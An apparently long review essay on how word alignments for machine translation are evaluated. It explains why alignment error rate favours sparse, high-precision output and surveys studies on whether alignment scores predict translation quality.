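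Martelli and colleagues also used a single type of link for the 14 language pairs of XL-WA and describe no merging step. Their guidelines draw on Lambert and colleagues' but omit the distinction between Sure and Possible links. Their conventions also differ from the Romansh ones. In an English-Spanish example, they link "1994" to both words of "de 1994", whereas such prepositions stay unlinked under the Romansh rules.

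These differences matter when researchers compare scores between languages. The Romansh study tests whether mBERT, a language model trained without Romansh data, still contains useful information about the language. Part of its evidence is that alignments based on mBERT have an error rate of 0.22, close to the 0.19 reported elsewhere for English-German. This is weak evidence because the two figures come from different references. Comparing systems on the Romansh reference is more informative. The best older statistical program had an error rate of 0.146 there, lower than mBERT's 0.22, but further training on German-Romansh text reduced mBERT's error rate to 0.09.

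*Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy. Its new reference has no Possible links either, so the error rate is one minus the balanced F-measure. The paper describes one program's alignments as reasonable, partly because their scores resemble earlier ones for English and Hindi.

*SilverAlign* (Koksal, 2024) creates references automatically, without human annotators, using machine translation and pairs of sentences that differ only slightly. This leaves no human disagreement to merge. However, the main evidence for the method is that scores against its references correlate with scores against human references in nine language pairs, so its credibility still depends on how people built the human references.

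Javorský and colleagues kept their annotators' work separate in their 2025 dataset of interpreted speeches. They would have liked the annotators to discuss their differences, but found this too slow and impractical. Most recordings have only one annotator.

The translators also divided the speeches into matching sections and labelled each match as a translation, a paraphrase, a summary and so on. Two translators annotated the same recording in only one case. On that recording, a simple program that used only two of the labels agreed with one translator on 76% of the words and with the other on 49%. Merging their annotations into one reference would have given a single figure and hidden this difference.

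Separate annotations help only where two people have annotated the same material. One translator handled all the recordings assigned to Spanish and marked sections nearly twice as long as the other translators did. Because nobody else annotated those recordings, the dataset can't show how much of the difference comes from the Spanish material and how much from the translator's habits.

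## Why alignment error rate rewards leaving links out

The formula for the alignment error rate (AER) uses the same three sets as precision and recall, namely the proposed links *A*, the Sure links *S* and the Possible links *P*:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Och and Ney's score penalizes a program for only two kinds of mistake, missing a Sure link and proposing a link that isn't even Possible. This fits their aim of being fair to defensible choices, and it explains why each annotator's Sure links get zero error against the merged reference.

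In the earlier example about the poor, the program proposed four links. Three were Possible, one of those three was also Sure, and the fourth was wrong. The reference had two Sure links, so the program's AER is 1 − (1 + 3) / (4 + 2), or 0.33. The proposed Sure link adds two to the numerator because it belongs to both sets. A link that is only Possible adds one, and a wrong link adds nothing. Every proposed link, right or wrong, adds one to the denominator.

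### An average with shifting weights

Written in terms of precision and recall, the formula becomes:

$$1 - \text{AER} = \frac{|A| \cdot \text{precision} + |S| \cdot \text{recall}}{|A| + |S|}$$

Goutte, Yamada and Gaussier (2004), in *Aligning words using matrix factorisation*, describe AER as a weighted average of precision and recall. Precision is weighted by the number of links the program proposed, and recall by the number of Sure links. In the example, precision is 0.75 with a weight of 4 and recall is 0.5 with a weight of 2, which averages to 0.67. The balanced F-measure is lower, at 0.60, because a harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller value.

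Och and Ney say they derived AER from the F-measure. The two are equivalent when every link in the reference is Sure, as in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, because the fraction then reduces to 2|*A* ∩ *S*| / (|*A*| + |*S*|). They differ when some links are only Possible.

Fraser and Marcu showed the difference with a counterexample. A reference has 100 Sure links, and two programs propose 100 links each.

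| | Proposed links that are Possible | Proposed links that are Sure | Precision | Recall | Balanced F | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second program | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

The F-measure penalises the second program for its lopsided result, but AER doesn't. Fraser gives a smaller version with four links per program, in which the second program loses one Sure link and gains two that are only Possible. The lost link is worth two points and the new ones are worth one each, so the error rate stays the same.

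Fraser and Marcu conclude that a program can get a good AER by favouring precision and guessing very few links. The counterexample shows only that AER can give the two programs the same score. AER favours fewer links because of the weights in its average. Proposing more links usually lowers a program's precision, and it also increases the weight of precision in the average.

### When an extra link lowers the error rate

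Adding one link to a program's output adds 1 to the denominator. It adds 2 to the numerator if the link is Sure, 1 if it is only Possible and 0 if it is wrong. The score improves if the amount added to the numerator is greater than the current value of the fraction, which is 1 − AER. A program that is unsure about a link should therefore propose it only if

$$\Pr(\text{Sure}) + \Pr(\text{Possible}) > 1 - \text{AER}$$

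where the chance of being Possible includes the chance of being Sure.

Consider a program whose AER is already 5%. If a link has no chance of being Sure, proposing it lowers the expected AER only if it is more than 95% likely to be Possible. If every link in the reference were Sure, a link's probabilities of being Sure and Possible would be equal, and a 48% chance would be enough. The Possible label, meant to make the reference more lenient, can therefore double the confidence a program needs before it proposes a doubtful link. The required confidence also rises as the program improves.

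Suppose a sentence pair has 40 Possible links, of which 10 are Sure. The table gives the AER for several outputs, and the AER each would have if the annotators had marked all 40 links as Sure.

| Output | AER with 10 Sure links | AER with 40 Sure links |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 Sure links | 0% | 60% |
| 9 of the Sure links | 5.3% | 63.3% |
| All 40 links | 0% | 0% |
| All 40 links and 4 wrong ones | 7.4% | 4.8% |

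When 10 of the 40 links are Sure, the program that finds all 40 and adds four wrong ones has an AER of 4/54, or 7.4%, which is worse than the AER of a program that misses one Sure link and all 30 optional ones. When all 40 links are Sure, the first program does far better than the second.

A program can gain only so much by leaving links out, because omitting a Sure link always raises the error rate. A program that proposed only five of the ten Sure links would have an AER of 33%.

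Switching to the balanced F-measure while keeping the Sure and Possible labels would not solve the problem either. The program with four mistakes would score 0.95, and the one with only the 10 Sure links would still score 1. Recall counts only Sure links, so the 30 missing links don't affect any score that combines recall with precision on the Possible links.

This arithmetic does not depend on language. An interpretability benchmark might list some circuit components that a method must find and others that it may include. If it used the same formula, it would also favour methods that leave out the optional components, even if those components contribute to the model's behaviour.

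### Och and Ney's own results

The English-French reference that Och and Ney built from Canadian parliamentary debates looks much like this example. By Fraser and Marcu's count, its 484 sentence pairs have 4,376 Sure links and 19,222 Possible ones, or about 9 Sure links among 40 Possible ones per pair. Sure links are scarce partly because the merging rule kept a link as Sure only when both annotators had called it Sure.

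Och and Ney used this reference to compare ways of combining alignments. The IBM models let each word in one language link to at most one word in the other, so a German compound such as "Zahnarzttermin" can't link to both "dentist's" and "appointment". To get around this, they ran the models in both directions. The intersection of the two results keeps only the links found both times, while the union keeps every link found at least once. A "refined" method starts with the intersection and adds some of the other links, mostly next to ones it already has. With the largest training set, about 1.5 million sentence pairs, the results were:

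| Method | Precision | Recall | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 96.8% | 92.3% | 5.2% |
| Refined | 91.5% | 95.5% | 7.0% |
| Union | 84.2% | 97.6% | 11.3% |

Earlier in the same paper, Och and Ney wrote that recall matters more for machine translation, so a translation system would probably use the union. They thought that people compiling dictionaries might prefer the intersection. Their score gives the intersection less than half the error rate of the union, so it ranks the two in the wrong order for translation.

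The weights help explain the gap. The published figures imply that the union proposed about twice as many links as there were Sure ones, so its precision counted about twice as much as its recall. They also imply that roughly 60% of the links the union added to the intersection were Possible and under 10% were Sure. The two probabilities add up to about 0.7, well below the 0.95 needed to improve on the intersection's error rate.

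Still, around 40% of the union's extra links were real mistakes, because they weren't even labeled Possible. Even the balanced F-measure is higher for the intersection (94.5%) than for the union (90.4%). The union scores higher only if α is below about 0.28, which gives recall much more weight than precision. Whether the extra links are worth the mistakes depends on what the alignment is for, and AER has no parameter to adjust for that.

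The intersection does not always have the lowest AER. Och and Ney also tested the methods on German-English conversations about appointments and travel. With the largest training set, the union had an AER of 6.0% and the intersection 7.2%, because the intersection missed more than 12% of the Sure links. The intersection beat the union with the three smaller training sets, and the refined method beat both at every training size.

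### A perfect score with 23% of the links

Goutte and colleagues had the same problem with a program that had to link every word, to a null word if necessary. They compared it with the intersection of two IBM alignments on the 447 English-French test pairs from the 2003 contest. One version of their program found 95.1% of the Sure links and 37.4% of the Possible ones, while the intersection found 90.0% and 28.4%. Yet their program's AER was 11.76%, compared with 5.71% for the intersection, because its precision was lower. About 15% of its links were not Possible, compared with 2% for the intersection.

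They point out that a program proposing exactly the Sure links would get a perfect AER of 0. It would produce only about 23% of the links in the reference. (Their paper gives 23% of the words, but the figure matches the share of links.) Fewer than half of the words in the test set have a Sure link.

AER's formula can give incomplete output a perfect score, so this criticism is valid even though Goutte and colleagues had an interest in criticising a score that made their program look bad. This bias doesn't explain all of their results, though. The Romanian-English reference contains only Sure links, so AER doesn't have the bias there, and their program still had a higher error rate than an older one of theirs. The older program left about 20% of the words unlinked. Linking the rest raised recall by up to 10 points but lowered precision by more, which suggests that many of those words were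 hard to align.

They considered two remedies. One was to edit the reference by hand until every word had a proper link, which would take a lot of time. The other was to have programs label their own links as Sure or Possible, as the annotators had. They expected this to improve the scores but weren't convinced that it would make the alignments more useful.

### How the share of Sure links changes the ranking

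Holmqvist and Ahrenberg credit the general result to Lambert and colleagues, who showed in 2005 that a reference with a large proportion of Possible links makes AER favour high-precision alignments. A year earlier, Lambert and Castell had compared the intersection and the union on two references with very different proportions of Possible links, in *Alignment of Parallel Corpora Exploiting Asymmetrically Aligned Phrases*. The table adds the results from Och and Ney's largest English-French test and from Holmqvist and Ahrenberg's larger English-Swedish one.

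| Test | Sure share of links | Intersection AER | Union AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French, Och and Ney | 23% | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| English-French, Lambert and Castell | 23% | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| English-Swedish, Holmqvist and Ahrenberg | 73% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| English-Spanish, Lambert and Castell | 100% | 27.6% | 18.6% |

The union scores best only on the reference without Possible links. But the languages, the texts and the amount of training data also differ, so the table alone can't show that the labels caused the change.

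Comparisons within a single reference are better evidence. Lambert and Castell rescored their English-French alignments after giving less weight to links between words that have many links, as Melamed had done. The intersection then did worse than the union, although only the weighting had changed. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg also calculated a balanced F-measure that treats all the links in their reference alike. The union scores higher on this measure, by 77.7% to 74.6%, but the intersection has the better AER. So the choice of score can reverse the ranking even when 73% of the links are Sure.

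The bias can also affect how researchers build their programs. Lambert and Castell's program tries to repair places where the alignments in the two directions disagree. Where it finds no good repair, it uses either the union or the intersection. They chose the union for English-Spanish and the intersection for English-French because those had scored best. Their repairs to the English-French intersection then added links, raising recall from 82.8% to 89.5% and lowering AER from 9.1% to 7.4%. Adding links can therefore lower AER if enough of them are Sure.

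Lambert and colleagues wrote their English-Spanish guidelines so that a large share of links would be Sure. According to TALP, the Barcelona research centre that distributes the reference, a link stays Sure if two of the three annotators call it Sure and the third calls it Possible. Fraser and Marcu go further and recommend using only Sure links. This removes the bias, but it unfairly penalizes programs that follow a different but reasonable convention, which Och and Ney wanted to avoid.

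### Bad alignments with no errors

A large set of Possible links causes another problem, which Lambert and Castell illustrate with a sentence pair from the English-French reference. "It is our hope to make a decision this week" is paired with "nous souhaitons parvenir à une décision cette semaine", literally "we wish to reach a decision this week". Only five links are Sure: "a" / "une", "decision" / "décision", "this" / "cette", "week" / "semaine" and the full stops. The annotators covered the rest with 24 Possible links, grouped in blocks.

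One alignment of this sentence adds links between "is our hope" and "nous souhaitons" and between "make" and "parvenir". Another links "nous" (we) to "to", "souhaitons" (wish) to "our", "parvenir" (reach) to "a", and "à" to "decision". The second is much worse, but both have an AER of 0.

The annotators linked every word on one side to every word on the other, presumably to record that the phrases correspond as wholes, not that "nous" means "to". But the score counts each of those links as an acceptable answer by itself. Lambert and Castell argue that a reference should include ambiguous links only if every combination it allows is equally correct. This is hard to achieve by labeling each link Possible, because such labels can't show that one link is acceptable only if another is present.

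### The score in later research

In 2007 Fraser and Marcu concluded that researchers should stop using AER. They suspected that it had already distorted published comparisons, especially for programs that allow each word at most one link. An earlier version of their paper names two such programs, one by Cherry and Lin and one by Taskar and colleagues. Both build on competitive linking, a method that links the pair of words with the strongest association, removes both words from consideration and repeats. This usually gives high precision and low recall. Fraser and Marcu thought the programs' improvements in AER would probably not carry over to translation, though they did not test those programs. Fraser later reported that programs tuned to AER could reach an AER of around 5% on the English-French reference with alignments that were very poor for translation.

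Some later researchers took the advice only in part. *A Supervised Word Alignment Method based on Cross-Language Span Prediction* (2020) uses the F-measure as its main score and gives AER where earlier work had reported nothing else. *WSPAlign* (2023) also treats AER as secondary because it favours precision. But for English-French, the reference on which Fraser and Marcu had demonstrated the problem, it reports only AER, because earlier studies had calculated the F-measure in too many different ways to compare. *WSPAlign* also follows a common practice of training the program on the Sure links alone and then testing it against both Sure and Possible links. A program trained this way learns to reproduce the Sure links, and an output of exactly those links gets a perfect AER.

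AER was still the main score in August 2026, when *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) tested ways to align whole documents without first splitting them into sentences. The paper reports AER for six language pairs, including English-French from the 2003 contest, and puts precision, recall and the F-measure in an appendix. Its best method reduced the average AER from 0.412 to 0.326. The method restricts the search to parts of the two documents that are similar in meaning, which prevents stray links between, for example, repeated names. AER readily rewards this kind of change, but the method also improved results in two tasks that use the alignments, checking whether a translation covers the whole original and finding differences in meaning between texts.

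## Whether better alignment scores produced better translations

A score that rewards leaving links out could still be useful if alignments with better scores led to better translations. Between 2006 and 2014 several groups tested this by building translation systems from alignments of known quality. Most judged the translations by BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Higher scores are better.

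### How links become phrase pairs

A phrase-based system accepts only phrase pairs that don't cut through a link. For an English phrase at positions *i*₁ to *i*₂ and a foreign phrase at positions *j*₁ to *j*₂, this means that every link (*i*, *j*) in the alignment must satisfy

$$i_1 \le i \le i_2 \iff j_1 \le j \le j_2$$

The rule doesn't restrict words without links, so they can join a neighbouring phrase or stay out of it. Wrong links and missing links therefore have opposite effects on the number of phrase pairs. In the earlier example of "They had gone." and "Ils étaient allés.", one wrong link cut the number from ten to four. Deleting the correct link between "had" and "étaient" raises it from ten to 15, counting only pairs that contain at least one link. The system loses "had" / "étaient" but gains six looser pairs, such as "They had" / "Ils" and "had gone" / "allés".

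On real text, an alignment with fewer links can yield many more phrase pairs. In *Going Beyond AER*, Ayan and Dorr (2006) extracted phrases of up to seven words from Chinese-English alignments and kept the ones relevant to their test text. The union of the two alignment directions gave 122,000 phrase pairs, while the intersection, which has far fewer links, gave about 3.5 million.

The system also uses the alignment to choose among these phrase pairs. It estimates each pair's probability from how often the pair appeared in the training text. It also applies lexical weighting, which rates a pair by how well the linked words inside it translate each other.

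### Damaging the alignments on purpose

Lopez and Resnik took just over a million Chinese-English sentence pairs, mostly news, and deliberately made the alignments worse. They cut the text into 10, 100 or 1,000 pieces, ran the alignment program on each piece separately and combined the results. The program learns less from a small piece, so its links get worse, but the translation system still trains on the same sentences. Precision and recall fell together, so the comparison doesn't depend on which of them a score weights more heavily.

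| Pieces | Precision | Recall | AER | BLEU | BLEU with an extra score that needs no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | 86.3% | 22.6% | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 82.5% | 27.7% | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 56.8% | 75.8% | 35.5% | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | 72.1% | 38.6% | 25.9 | 26.7 |

Worse alignments gave worse translations, but BLEU fell by only 2.1 points when AER rose by 16. The first 5 points of that rise lowered BLEU by 0.3, and Lopez and Resnik note that the best alignment programs of the time often differed by much less than 5 points in AER.

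To find out why the effect was so small, they had the system list 1,000 candidate translations for each test sentence and picked the candidates that gave the best BLEU. The worst alignment reached 37.4 this way and the best 40.6, both far above what the system had chosen. Even the bad alignments had supplied the phrases for good translations, but the system failed to pick them. Adding a score computed from the training text without using the alignments narrowed the gap between the best and worst alignments from 2.1 points to 1.2. This improvement is less certain than the main result, because the gap barely changed on the text used to tune the system.

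Xu and Chen (2011), in *How Much Can We Gain from Supervised Word Alignment?*, trained a translation system on 280,000 words of Chinese-English text that people had aligned by hand, and treated the human links as perfect. A weak automatic alignment, with an F-measure of 0.61 against those links, gave a BLEU of 18.7. A stronger one, with an F-measure of 0.76, gave 21.9, and the human links gave 22.7. Raising the F-measure from 0.61 to 0.76 therefore added 3.2 points of BLEU, while raising it the rest of the way to 1 added less than one point.

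An alignment program can do no better than match the reference perfectly, so this system had little left to gain. Xu and Chen suspect that much of the remaining difference between the program's alignments and the human ones was arbitrary, since annotators of this text agreed with each other only about 90% of the time. Their system also had features designed to discount bad translation rules and a language model trained on about 9 billion words of English, so a cruder system might have gained more from better alignments.

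Some improved alignments did lead to better translations. Haghighi (2009) reports that a program with the best AER on a Chinese-English test set also gained 1.1 BLEU points over GIZA++. Ganchev, Graça and Taskar (2008), in *Better Alignments = Better Translations?*, concede that more accurate alignments often improve translation little or not at all, but they got significant gains on six language pairs with alignments better suited to phrase-based systems. Graça (2009) reports significant improvements in 16 of 18 tests of these methods. Xu and Chen trained their GIZA++ baseline on more text, and they think the larger gains reported elsewhere are partly due to weaker baselines.

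### Which score follows BLEU

If alignment quality affects translation, a good alignment score should at least rank alignments by the quality of the translations they produce. Fraser and Marcu tested this by changing only the links, keeping the translation system and its training text fixed. Like Lopez and Resnik, they made some alignments worse by cutting up the text. They made others better by giving the alignment program up to eight times as much text, then removing the extra text before training the translation system. They also combined the two alignment directions in three ways (union, intersection and refined), which varied the balance of precision and recall as well as overall quality.

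They measured how closely each score was linearly related to BLEU using *r*², which is 1 if the points lie on a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table gives the results for a French-English training set of 8.4 million English words. For the Sure-only rows, they re-annotated the first 110 sentences of the old reference under the Blinker rules.

| Reference | Score | *r*² with BLEU |
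|---|---|---|
| Sure and Possible | AER | 0.16 |
| Sure and Possible | F-measure, α = 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Sure and Possible | F-measure, α = 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Sure only | F-measure, α = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Sure only | F-measure, α = 0.4 | 0.85 |

AER barely predicted translation quality. The F-measure predicted it much better once Fraser and Marcu tuned α, the weight on precision, for each dataset. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. The resulting *r*² was 0.93 for Arabic-English with a medium-sized training set, 0.90 for Arabic-English with a large one, and 0.94 for Romanian-English. Large French-English reached only 0.64, which disappointed them. They had tested their system on Arabic for a long time but not on French, and they suspected that some hidden factor appeared only with the large French set.

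### Explaining BLEU or fitting it

Choosing the best of nine values of the weight α on the same alignments used to report *r*² tends to make *r*² higher than it would be on new data. Davis, Xie and Small object in *All Links are not the Same* that using a different α for each dataset amounts to using a different score for each.

Two patterns suggest that Fraser and Marcu had found a real effect. All their best weights were below 0.5, so recall always mattered more than precision. The weights were also stable within a language. On the Sure-only references, 0.4 was best for both sizes of the French training set and 0.1 for both sizes of the Arabic one. Choosing α on the medium set and using it on the large one would therefore have given the same results, 0.64 for French and 0.90 for Arabic. This test would be stronger if the medium sets were not parts of the large ones.

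Other groups found that the best balance depends on how much text the translation system has. Lambert, Petitrenaud and colleagues (2010) compared ten alignments on five tasks in *Statistical Analysis of Alignment Characteristics for Phrase-based Machine Translation*. With 34.6 million words of Spanish-English text, BLEU rose with recall, and the union gave the best translations. On a small set of Chinese-English travel phrases, the union gave the worst. The researchers also measured many properties of the alignments, such as the number of links and how often links cross, and none correlated significantly with BLEU on all five tasks.

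Stymne, Tiedemann and Nivre (2014), in *Estimating Word Alignment Quality for SMT Reordering Tasks*, found the same shift in German-English. The best α for predicting translation quality was 0.3 with 2 million training sentences and 0.5 with 170,000. A plausible explanation is that sparse alignments produce many loose phrase pairs during phrase extraction. A system with little text may need these extra pairs even if many are poor, while a system with plenty of text already has good ones.

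But training size doesn't account for all the weights. Fraser and Marcu's Romanian set had under a million English words, yet its best α was 0.2, which still favours recall. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg tested four English-Swedish alignments and found a best α of 0.6 in both directions with 100,000 sentence pairs. With 700,000 pairs, the best α was 0.1 for translating into Swedish and 0.5 for translating into English. The alignments, the reference and the training text were the same in both directions, so they can't have caused this difference. The difference may not be real, since it is easy to find a weight that fits only four alignments. For the same reason, their correlation of 0.99 at the best weights is less impressive than it looks.

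I think the preference for recall in large phrase-based systems is a real finding, supported by several groups, but that the exact weights mostly fit particular datasets. To find the right α for a new system, a researcher must first build translations from many alignments, which already shows which alignment translates best. Fraser and Marcu mainly wanted the weighted score for developing alignment programs, when training a new translation system after every change would be slow. For final comparisons, they recommend measuring performance in the task itself.

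### A correct link that does harm

Some German verbs split in two. In "wie sieht es ... aus?", the German for "how about ...?", "aus" belongs to the verb "sieht", although a phrase about a Tuesday morning can stand between them. *AER* (Vilar, Popović and Ney, 2006) shows a sentence in which a program correctly links "aus" to "about". Because of that link, the system can't extract the useful pair "wie sieht es" / "how about" without including everything up to "aus", and that long phrase will almost never occur again.

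Vilar and colleagues dealt with this by deleting links that lie far from their neighbours, including correct ones. They also made a second kind of alignment for a tuple-based system, which translates with a sequence of small units, each pairing one source word with the target words that belong to it. This system needs every target word to have exactly one link, and no links may cross. They therefore reordered the German words and forced the alignment to meet these conditions, whether or not a bilingual person would have drawn the links that way.

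They tried both kinds in both systems, using about 750,000 German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

| Alignment | AER | BLEU, phrase-based system | BLEU, tuple-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.8% | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Adapted to the phrase-based system | 24.2% | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Adapted to the tuple-based system | 26.4% | 24.5 | 19.4 |

Each change made the alignment worse by AER, but improved BLEU only in the system it was made for. The gain of 0.2 in the phrase-based system is too small to prove much. The tuple-based results are stronger evidence, because BLEU rose by 1.2 with the alignment adapted to that system and fell by 3.4 with the one adapted to the phrase-based system. The F-measure also fell for both adapted alignments, so it did no better than AER.

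Vilar and colleagues nevertheless defend AER as a good measure of alignment quality, because people who look at alignments can see that those with lower error rates are better. They blame the mismatch between the models that produce the alignment and the model that later uses it. A perfect translation model might translate better with every improvement in the links, but real models can translate worse when an alignment contains structures they weren't built to handle, even correct ones. Vilar and colleagues suggest going back to treating the alignment as a hidden variable, which the translation system would infer during training.

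This defence works if "alignment quality" means agreement with what a bilingual person would draw. But most researchers cared about the score because they assumed that agreement with people would lead to better translations, and accepting the defence means giving up that assumption. Vilar and colleagues accept this, and conclude that future work on alignment for translation should always report translation results.

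Ayan and Dorr found the same kind of mismatch within a single phrase-based system. They compared a high-precision alignment with a high-recall one, changing only the rule for extracting phrases. The usual "loose" rule allows unlinked words at the edge of a phrase, while a "tight" rule forbids them.

| Alignment | Chinese, loose | Chinese, tight | Arabic, loose | Arabic, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
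| High precision | 26.1 | 22.7 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| High recall | 24.5 | 23.2 | 45.8 | 43.7 |

For both languages, the high-precision alignment gave the better BLEU score under the loose rule and the worse one under the tight rule. No score computed only from the links can predict both rankings, because the links were the same under both rules.

Ayan and Dorr conclude that alignments which favour precision are better for translation, which seems to contradict Fraser and Marcu. Ayan and Dorr's training sets were fairly small, which may explain part of the conflict. On Chinese, their best alignment also had almost as much recall as the high-recall alignment they compared it with (80.5% against 82.6%) and far higher precision (87.8% against 61.9%), so its success is weak evidence about whether precision or recall matters more.

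### Counting phrases or words

Some researchers tried to fix the score by changing what it counts. Ayan and Dorr's consistent phrase error rate (CPER) compares the phrase pairs that a program's alignment allows with those that the human alignment allows. It equals one minus the balanced F-measure over the two sets.

This changes which error scores worse in the sentence "They had gone." If all four links are Sure, a program that misses "had" / "étaient" has an AER of 0.14, and one that adds "They" / "allés" has an AER of 0.11. The missing link leaves nine of the ten correct phrase pairs but adds six incorrect ones, for a CPER of 0.28. The wrong link removes six of the ten correct pairs, for a higher CPER of 0.43.

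With phrases of up to three words, CPER ranked Ayan and Dorr's five Chinese-English alignments in the same order as BLEU, while AER swapped two of them. With phrases of up to seven words, CPER swapped the same two, and on Arabic neither ranking matched BLEU's exactly. Ayan and Dorr concluded that it was "infeasible" to find a direct correlation between AER, or even CPER, and automatic translation scores, because phrase extraction and phrase scoring affect the outcome too much. Vilar and colleagues also objected that a score built around phrases would probably do badly for other kinds of translation system.

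Davis and colleagues counted words instead, with a scheme that resembles the weighting used for Blinker. Each word has half a unit of weight, and the total for a group of connected words is split equally among its links. A one-to-one link therefore weighs 1. If two words are linked as a block to three others, the five words have 2.5 units in total, so each of the six links weighs 5/12. The score is an F-measure calculated over these weights.

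They followed Fraser and Marcu's method, using 30 French-English alignments, and left α at 0.5. The new score had an *r*² of 0.88 with BLEU, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary balanced F-measure and 0.72 for AER. On Romanian-English, it reached 0.87 and the other two 0.73. A score that correlates this well with BLEU without a tuned weight would address their own objection to α.

However, the French result depends heavily on how null links are handled. When Davis and colleagues removed all null links from the programs' output before scoring, *r*² rose to 0.87 for AER and fell to 0.81 for the new score. When they added a null link for every unlinked word, *r*² fell to 0.08 for AER and 0.19 for the new score. The translations were identical in all three cases, because the translation system ignored null links. Davis and colleagues suggest that null links may also have played a large part in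 Fraser and Marcu's poor results for AER.

### Whether a reference should have only Sure links

Vilar and colleagues labelled both Sure and Possible links in the 508 sentences they annotated. They rejected Fraser and Marcu's advice to use only Sure links, as the Blinker rules do, because they found this too restrictive for real texts. Translators often rephrase the meaning to suit the target language, and Possible links can record the loose correspondences that result.

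For predicting BLEU, the labels seem to matter less than the weight α. On Fraser and Marcu's medium French set, changing α with the old labels raised *r*² from 0.20 to 0.80, while re-annotating the text and keeping α at 0.5 raised it only to 0.67. On the large French set, the old labels with a tuned α reached 0.62, close to the 0.64 for the new labels. Fraser and Marcu expect an existing reference with Possible links to give only slightly worse results.

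Deleting the Possible links from an old reference doesn't produce a good Sure-only reference. Davis and colleagues tried this with the English-French data, and the *r*² of the balanced F-measure fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Requiring programs to find all the Possible links lowered it to 0.01. The old reference has about 9 Sure links per sentence pair, while Fraser and Marcu's new annotation has about 21. Their annotators had to make a fresh decision about each doubtful link, and the old labels don't include those decisions. Davis and colleagues still side with Fraser and Marcu because they regard the Possible links as much lower in quality.

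As a compromise, Holmqvist and Ahrenberg kept the Possible label and used it sparingly, but this did not make AER a reliable predictor of translation quality. With the large training set, the correlation *r* between one minus AER and BLEU was −0.59 for translation into Swedish and −0.01 for translation into English, so a better AER went with the same or worse translations. With the small training set, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.84. Each correlation is based on only four alignments.

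Xu and Chen's experiment, which also bears on the dispute, used hand-aligned text with "special" links. These resemble Possible links and carry information about tense, what a pronoun refers to, or which word modifies which. Including them lowered BLEU from 22.7 to 20.8, below the result for the better automatic alignment, because they blocked the extraction of useful translation rules. Xu and Chen blame the translation models of the time, which couldn't use the information, rather than the annotators' decision to draw the links. They hope for better models that can use it.

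I think Fraser and Marcu are right about references for developing phrase-based systems, and Vilar and colleagues are right about references for describing how two texts correspond. Annotators who want a reference to serve both purposes could label doubtful links in enough detail for users to remove the ones that don't suit them. Labels like these let Xu and Chen compare the two versions.

### Opposite preferences in one system

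Stymne and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an alignment can be good for one purpose and bad for another. They made 25 German-English alignments, using five alignment models and five ways of combining the two alignment directions, and scored them against 987 hand-aligned sentences. They then tested the alignments in ordinary translation and in two other tasks within a translation system.

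One job was to learn rules for moving German words into English order before translating them. The other was to reorder the German training text temporarily to make a second round of alignment easier. The table shows the correlation *r* of BLEU with alignment precision and with recall, and the α at which the weighted F-measure correlated best with BLEU.

| Use of the alignment | Precision | Recall | Best α |
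|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting phrases for translation | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| Learning reordering rules | 0.74 | −0.27 | 0.6 |
| Reordering before a second alignment | 0.83 | −0.58 | 0.8 |

The intersection gave the worst translations when the system extracted phrases from it, but some of the best when the system learned reordering rules from it. This makes sense because the rules come from places where links cross. A program can learn good rules from only some of the crossings if those are reliable, but it learns bad rules from false ones. High-precision alignments worked better for reordering with small training sets too, whereas the best balance of precision and recall for phrase extraction depended on the amount of text. The temporary reordering lowered BLEU below the baseline with every alignment, so the last row of the table shows which kinds of alignment lowered it least.

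The experiments showed that an alignment's quality depends on what it is used for. The best links for a translation system vary with its extraction rule, how much training text it has and what it uses the links for, and one fixed score can't reflect all of these. The same probably applies to interpretability, where an explanation that matches a reference might help with one task and not another, but this is an inference from the word alignment results and needs to be tested separately.

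### BLEU as a stand-in for translation quality

All of this evidence measures translation quality with BLEU, which is itself a comparison with human reference translations. Fraser and Marcu used BLEU only to compare versions of one system that differed only in their alignments. They make no claim about how well it measures absolute translation quality or compares very different systems. Xu and Chen warn that BLEU is very sensitive to the number of human translations in the test set. They had an average of 1.7 per sentence, while other researchers often had four, and they expect that more translations would have increased their measured gain from human links.

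Which alignment does best can also depend on the automatic score. Besides BLEU, Vilar and colleagues used NIST, another overlap score, and two error rates that count wrong words, one of which ignores word order. In the phrase-based system, the alignment adapted to that system had the best BLEU score but the worst result on the other three, and the reverse was true of the alignment made for the tuple-based system. The differences are small, and Vilar and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to having tuned the systems for BLEU. But by any of the other three scores, the phrase-based results would not have supported their argument about adapted alignments.

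Human ratings of the translations would be better evidence. Davis and colleagues wanted to compare their score with such ratings but had only BLEU. According to Stymne and colleagues, Och and Ney looked at human ratings in 2000 and found that AER correlated with people's judgements of sentence quality but not with an automatic count of wrong words.

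## Human alignments as a test of what translation models attend to

In the mid-2010s, neural networks began to replace phrase-based translation systems. A neural model learns from whole sentence pairs and has no phrase table, so nobody has to align the words first. But researchers wanted to know how these models produced each word of a translation, and they already had sentence pairs in which people had linked the corresponding words. They began to score explanations of the models against those links.

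### Why attention looked like an alignment

The usual neural translation model has an encoder, which turns each source word into a vector, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. At each step *t*, the decoder gives every source position *i* an attention weight α. The weights add up to 1 and set how much of each source vector *v* goes into the mixture that the decoder receives:

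$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

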